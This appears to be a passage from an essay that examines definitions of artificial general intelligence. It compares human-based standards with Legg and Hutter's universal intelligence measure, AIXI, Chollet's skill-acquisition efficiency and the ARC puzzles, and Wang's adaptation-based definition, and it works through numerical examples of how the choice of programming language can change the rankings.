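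If the field must have a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal could easily create an illusion of consensus too, since nearly everyone would endorse it but many would disagree about what benefits people. They want the public to settle such disagreements democratically, but the public could also debate the meaning of AGI.

The achievements of 2026 also make it hard to argue that pursuing general systems is bad engineering. Critics can still object that a few rich companies chose the goal, and no one knows what other researchers might have done with the same money. But this objection is about what people should build, not whether the goal is clearly defined.

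### Which definitions do the objections damage?

How much damage each objection does depends on whether a definition requires human processes, human abilities or a human level of performance.

| Objection | Copying human processes | Matching human abilities | Reaching a human threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are not general | Serious, since a faithful copy would share human limits | Partial, since the list omits useful abilities that people lack | Slight |
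| "Human" is not a fixed standard | Slight | Partial, since it affects the pass marks more than the list | Serious, until someone specifies the people, tasks and tools |
| Comparison with people biases the judge | Serious, since a sound but unfamiliar method would fail | Partial, since a failed test may not reveal a missing ability | Partial, if people and machines face different conditions |
| AGI is the wrong goal | Affects the goal, not the definition | Affects the goal, not the definition | Affects the goal, not the definition |

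The vagueness of "human" is mainly a problem for setting thresholds. Nearly all adults can remember, reason and perceive, so someone can list these abilities without deciding whose memory to use as the pass mark. The limits of human ability, however, matter little for a threshold. Testers can compare a model with Magnus Carlsen at chess even though he loses to computers, just as parents can measure a child against an older brother who isn't especially tall.

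The criticisms are strongest against definitions that require AGI to copy human mental processes, but few people now define AGI that way. Hendrycks and colleagues do not require a machine's memory to work like a person's, and OpenAI's charter does not mention mental processes. Their definitions have other weaknesses, which they could fix by adding abilities that people lack or by specifying exactly which people a system has to match.

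### The case for comparing AI with people

Because people are available for testing, ARC Prize could set a definite standard for machines by having members of the public play its games. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote François Chollet, who created the original ARC benchmark, as saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create a benchmark that is easy for humans but impossible for AI. His proposal uses people to choose the questions but doesn't require a machine to think like them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical because, in practice, each new benchmark becomes another contest for the highest score.

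Stating a human threshold can also keep the meaning of AGI from drifting. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. A definition that specifies which people a machine is compared with, and on which tasks, rules out both readings.

Human beings are the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research on LLMs has to begin with human abilities, but they want researchers to use these abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a condition of success. Similarly, astronomers searching for life elsewhere look for water because life on Earth depends on it. This is a sensible place to begin, but it would be a mistake to define life as something that needs water. Millière and Rathkopf expect researchers to revise the list of abilities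 as they learn how LLMs work, perhaps until it no longer resembles the human one.

The practical case for a human standard is that AI is used in a world arranged around people. A driving examiner watches someone for less than an hour and trusts them on roads the test didn't cover, because people who pass tend to have the other abilities that driving requires. Anyone who gives a model a person's job needs to know where this kind of trust would be misplaced, and can find out only by comparing the model with people. Aguilera Briones takes seriously the argument that a system doing expert work across many paid jobs has met any standard worth caring about. But he points out that whoever makes this claim often chooses the tasks, so the result may not apply beyond them.

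Guest (2026), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, argues that "all AI implicates human cognition" because people use AI systems, label the data behind them and take inspiration from the mind when designing them. Guest therefore defines AI as a relationship in which a device appears to do some of a person's cognitive work. An alarm clock counts as AI under this definition because it does the job of a knocker-upper, someone paid to wake people for work.

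The same device can have opposite effects on different people. A calculator saves time for an adult who knows arithmetic, but it can prevent a child from learning to add. Testing the calculator alone would not reveal this difference. Guest concludes that researchers should study what happens between people and machines instead of scoring machines in isolation. This is good advice for anyone who wants to know how AI will affect a school or an office. Guest also believes that LLMs harm people's skills whenever they write essays for them. That seems too sweeping, since someone who already knows how to write essays could use an LLM as the adult uses the calculator.

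Guest's argument supports human-based definitions of AGI less than it first appears to. A concept of AI that includes alarm clocks does not distinguish general systems from narrow ones, and Guest offers no other way to distinguish them. Guest also rejects giving psychological tests to AI models, because doing so means assuming from the start that a model has a psychology comparable to a living creature's.

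People can be involved in every stage of making and using something without being the standard for judging it. People build telescopes, look through them, and want them only because they are interested in seeing. Astronomers still rate a telescope by the finest detail it can separate, however far this exceeds what an eye can do. A buyer will also want to know whether she could see Saturn's rings with it, which does require comparing it with her own eyes.

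## Can general intelligence be defined without reference to humans?

Astronomers agree on what a telescope should do, but there is no similar agreement about intelligent systems. Anyone who defines general intelligence without mentioning people still has to decide which tasks count and how much each one matters, but can't base those decisions on what people do.

### A score across every environment

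Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence mathematically. They collected ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and looked for what these had in common. They summarized the common features as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then defined each part of that summary precisely.

An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it, such as a person, a dog or a program. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. One head is the best guess if the coins are fair, but if they are not, a good agent will notice and change its guesses. Rewards replace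 instructions because a dog or a simple program could not understand instructions.

Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program can describe, as long as its rewards never add up to more than 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally, and simpler ones count for more. The complexity of an environment, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long random string has a high *K*, because the program has to contain nearly the whole string. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the agent's score is

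*Υ* = 2^(−*K*₁)*V*₁ + 2^(−*K*₂)*V*₂ + 2^(−*K*₃)*V*₃ + …

where each *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter regard the preference for 10 as part of intelligence, so they want agents that favor simple explanations to do better on average.

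Narrow systems score badly, as they should. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score below a crude program that only records which actions have earned reward after each observation. This is because chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many, and the crude program earns a little reward in a great many of them. The score also doesn't depend on how an agent works. Legg and Hutter accept that even Block's impossibly large table of answers would be intelligent if it earned enough reward.

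### Changing the programming language

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and so does *K*. To keep the sum short, suppose there are only three environments.

| Environment | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward | *K* and weight in one language | *K* and weight in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1, so 1/2 | 1, so 1/2 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2, so 1/4 | 3, so 1/8 |
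| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3, so 1/8 | 4, so 1/16 |

In the first language, A scores 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.4875 and B scores 0.2 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5375, so B is more intelligent. The other language needs one more bit to describe each of the second and third environments, so A scores about 0.469 and B about 0.369. A is now more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

A translator program can convert programs from one language to another, so the choice of language changes *K* by at most the translator's length. This difference is small for many purposes, but here a single bit was enough to reverse the ranking. Even with a very short translator of 1,000 bits, an environment's weight could change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

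Hutter later helped to show how much the choice of language can distort the scores. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward for ever and another brings none. Someone can design a language that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent then scores above 0.999 if it starts with the right action and below 0.001 if it starts with the wrong one. By a similar method, they show that a suitable language can give almost the highest possible score to any behaviour a program can produce, including doing nothing. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

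These languages are contrived, and nobody would choose one to measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple languages would make little difference for highly intelligent machines. That may be true when one agent is far better than another. Excluding contrived languages still requires a rule for recognising them. One suggested rule allows only languages with a short translator to and from some standard language, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard language. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to find a natural choice by comparing how easily languages can simulate one another, but found that his method had no solution.

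The choice of language also affects what counts as perfect behaviour. The highest-scoring agent possible is a theoretical one that Hutter named AIXI. It considers every environment that fits its observations so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. With a badly chosen language, AIXI starts out almost certain that departing from some routine will end all future reward. As long as the routine yields a reasonable reward, AIXI never departs from it, and so never gets evidence that the prediction was wrong.

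A system that only makes predictions does not get stuck like this, because each wrong prediction is evidence against its assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making AIXI explore more can ease the problem, but an agent that tries everything will sometimes try something disastrous. Exploration can also make an agent depend less on its starting assumptions, but it does not determine which language a tester should use for scoring.

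### A quantity nobody can calculate

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method can find *K*. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time and others run forever, and no procedure can always distinguish the two.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, although they can check for only some kinds. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could write a program whose very regular output passed them all. Defining intelligence as success on a fixed set of benchmarks has the same weakness.

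Approximations are possible. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random and weighting an agent's results by the length of each environment's program. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, though they warn that this is "not straightforward". An earlier test by Hernández-Orallo, the C-Test, replaces *K* with a measure that can be calculated because it also counts running time. In one question, the test-taker must find the next letter in a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because two series alternate. People have taken the C-Test with sensible results, but it only tests their ability to spot patterns, not to act.

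Majumdar argues that the difficulty applies to AGI in general, because no computable procedure can correctly decide for every possible system whether it is an AGI. This limit matters less in practice, since doctors also diagnose illnesses without a procedure that is right for every patient.

### Does generality need assumptions?

The no-free-lunch theorem, which LeCun and his co-authors used to argue against general systems, is also relevant to whether anyone can measure generality without assumptions. Suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to predict the third. One learner always repeats the last digit it saw, and another always switches. Each is right about four of the eight possible strings, so they do equally well if all the strings count equally. If 000 and 111 count for more, the learner that repeats does better.

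Legg and Hutter answer the theorem by pointing out that their measure gives environments different weights. This fully answers the charge that universal intelligence is impossible. But an agent then earns a high score partly because its assumptions match the weights, so the weights need a justification.

Majumdar finds a similar difficulty in defining AGI as a system that can solve any problem. If "any" includes problems that no program can solve, AGI is impossible. If the definition excludes enough problems to make AGI possible, its meaning depends mostly on which problems it excludes. Legg and Hutter avoid the first difficulty because they add up rewards without requiring success in every environment. They avoid the second only if simplicity justifies how they weight those environments.

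A universal weighting can also be a poor guide to usefulness in the world people live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want AIXI to drive their car, because systems that start with knowledge of the Earth do better here. A driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving, so the choice between them depends on where someone wants to use them.

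### Chollet's case for keeping the human frame

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) rejects a single scale for all minds. He first objects that developers can get a high score on a test of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat the best human players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days. The program could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters.

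Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is an average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters. Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start. Experience is the useful new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is higher when the behaviour that worked in training needs more changes to work in the test.

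Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. If one needs 0.3 of experience and the other 0.7, the first scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5 and the second 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.75. The first is twice as intelligent on this task, although they finish equally skilled.

Chollet measures difficulty, priors and experience by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate his formula exactly either, and it too depends on the choice of programming language. These problems do less harm to his proposal because he uses the formula mainly to guide the design of tests and does not claim it is the one true definition.

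He is also more cautious about simplicity. Suppose a learner is told that the point −0.75 on a line is labelled "false" and the point 0.15 is labelled "true". The rule "positive numbers are true" is short and fits both points, but it fails if −0.1 turns out to be true. A learner that kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would get −0.1 right. The example does not refute Legg and Hutter, because AIXI keeps every explanation that fits and can fall back on another when the simplest one fails. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, welcoming their focus on performance in many environments but rejecting their appeal to Occam's razor. The paper is about decisions with missing data. If half the patients drop out of a drug trial, the simplest assumption is that they did as well as those who stayed, and it could be badly wrong.

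Chollet calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but "necessary". His main argument is that nobody can measure intelligence without choosing a range of tasks, and that tasks relevant to humans are the only range researchers can sensibly assess at present. Like LeCun, he does not think people are general in any absolute sense. For example, they are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one.

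The argument shows that a tester has to choose some range of tasks, but not that it must be the human one. A biologist could choose the problems dolphins face, and an engineer could choose the problems a probe would face on another planet. Chollet accepts that forms of intelligence very different from ours could exist and have value, so his reason for starting with people is practical.

According to the theory from which he takes his priors, many other animals, especially other primates, share most of them with humans. The theory describes what babies know at birth, and he uses it because he wants people and machines to start with the same knowledge, so that comparisons between them are fair. The priors are the expectations that objects hold together and persist and that some things act towards goals, along with a basic grasp of small numbers, shapes and distances.

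### What the ARC puzzles leave out

Chollet built the original ARC benchmark on these priors. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Chollet left out language, learned symbols such as arrows, and games such as chess that people may have practised. He also left out reading and writing, which psychologists include among human abilities, because he thinks an efficient learner could acquire them. The puzzles don't involve other people or the passage of time, though ARC-AGI-3 has since added games in which the player has to act and explore.

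A score on the original puzzles is the share that a system solves. It measures efficiency only if the test-takers start with similar knowledge, and Chollet said that systems that start with more should not take the test. LLMs have read far more than any person, which seems to rule them out. His formula is more lenient because it gives little weight to knowledge unrelated to the task, such as Roman law. But outsiders don't know how much of a model's training helped with grid puzzles, so they cannot tell how efficiently it learned to solve them.

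*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, questions whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but says it is hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. The difference matters for AGI. If a system came out of training able to do every human job, doing those jobs would count for little on Chollet's measure, because the system would have nothing left to learn. An employer would care more about whether it could do the jobs, though Chollet's measure would matter to her when the work changed and the system had to learn new tasks.

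### Wang and the model that stops learning

Pei Wang's definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", does not name any tasks. A doctor in an emergency ward works under both conditions. She does not know everything about her patient, and she has to act before she can consider every possibility. For Wang, intelligence is what lets a system cope in such circumstances by learning from experience.

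On this definition, a model that never learns after training is not intelligent, however well it performs, because it only applies the result of a training process that adapted. Chollet similarly treats the process that produces a skill as intelligent and the finished program as its product. He compares such a program to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof.

Current LLMs are hard to classify by this distinction. Companies usually stop adjusting a model's parameters before releasing it, but the model can still use examples and corrections from earlier in a conversation. GPT-6.2 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games this way. By Wang's standard, it seems to have some intelligence during the conversation and then to lose what it learned unless the surrounding software saves it. A model that did not use anything from earlier in the conversation would have no intelligence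 by that standard.

AIXI also fails Wang's test, although it has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's. It learns, but it needs unlimited computing power, so its resources are never insufficient. Legg and Hutter think this shows that resource limits do not belong in the definition. They argue that mentioning limits adds nothing if every real system has them, and that if someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent. They add that people would not consider a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

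Wang's definition can withstand most of these objections. Even a very powerful computer has insufficient resources if its problems are hard enough, so the condition excludes only systems that have enough time and knowledge for everything they face. One such system is a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game, and few people would call it intelligent. The condition still narrows the definition, because many real programs fail it.

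### Where people come back in

Newer proposals also try to measure adaptation without a list of human abilities. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) describes a stage between narrow AI and AGI in which a system does well on many kinds of task without any settings that people have to choose. Engineers now choose dozens, such as how quickly a model adjusts to new data, and Kriuk admits that no existing system works without them. Counting these settings is an objective measure of how much a system relies on engineers, but a system with none could still be bad at most things. Kriuk therefore also requires "competitive" performance across "diverse" tasks, and a tester has to decide what both words mean.

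| Definition | Which tasks count | What counts as success | What the system or tester assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Every environment a program can describe | Rewards from the environment | Simpler environments matter more, in some programming language |
| Chollet | Those relevant to people | Learning skills that people value | Knowledge that babies have at birth |
| Wang | Whatever the system meets | Adapting through experience | Knowledge and resources always fall short |
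| Kriuk | A diverse set | Competitive performance | The system needs no settings chosen by people |

Chollet states his human standard openly. Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric", and the formula supports this claim because it does not mention any human trait. The choice of language is arbitrary, but that does not necessarily make the measure human-centred. The arbitrariness is a different fault, and may be a worse one for anyone comparing two AI models, since an employer can at least use a comparison with humans.

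Applying the measure still depends on human choices. Rewards are easy to supply in a computer game, where the designer decides what earns points, but much harder to identify for the ocean in *Solaris*. The ocean does very well if a scientist counts keeping the planet in a stable orbit as success, but badly if she counts answering her radio signals. Tests on animals have the same problem. Rats learn some relationships more easily by smell than by their other senses, so a researcher who relies on pictures may underestimate them.

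People also serve as a check on a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter admit that humans might not score much higher on their measure than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. If a test based on the measure ranked people below a crude learning program, most researchers would reasonably suspect the test, since a more exact concept still has to resemble the one it replaces. Checking a definition against people does not make it human-based, just as checking the first thermometers against the feeling of warmth did not make temperature a human property.

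A threshold for AGI is harder to set without reference to people. Legg and Hutter provide a scale but do not mark the point on it where general intelligence begins. Wang's definition does not specify how widely a system must be able to adapt, and it would count some simple animals as intelligent. The obvious way to choose a threshold is to measure how well people do and require the same of machines, but someone with a specific purpose can choose one without this comparison. For example, a regulator worried about attacks on power stations could set the threshold at the ability to break into an unfamiliar network without help, whether or not any person could do it.
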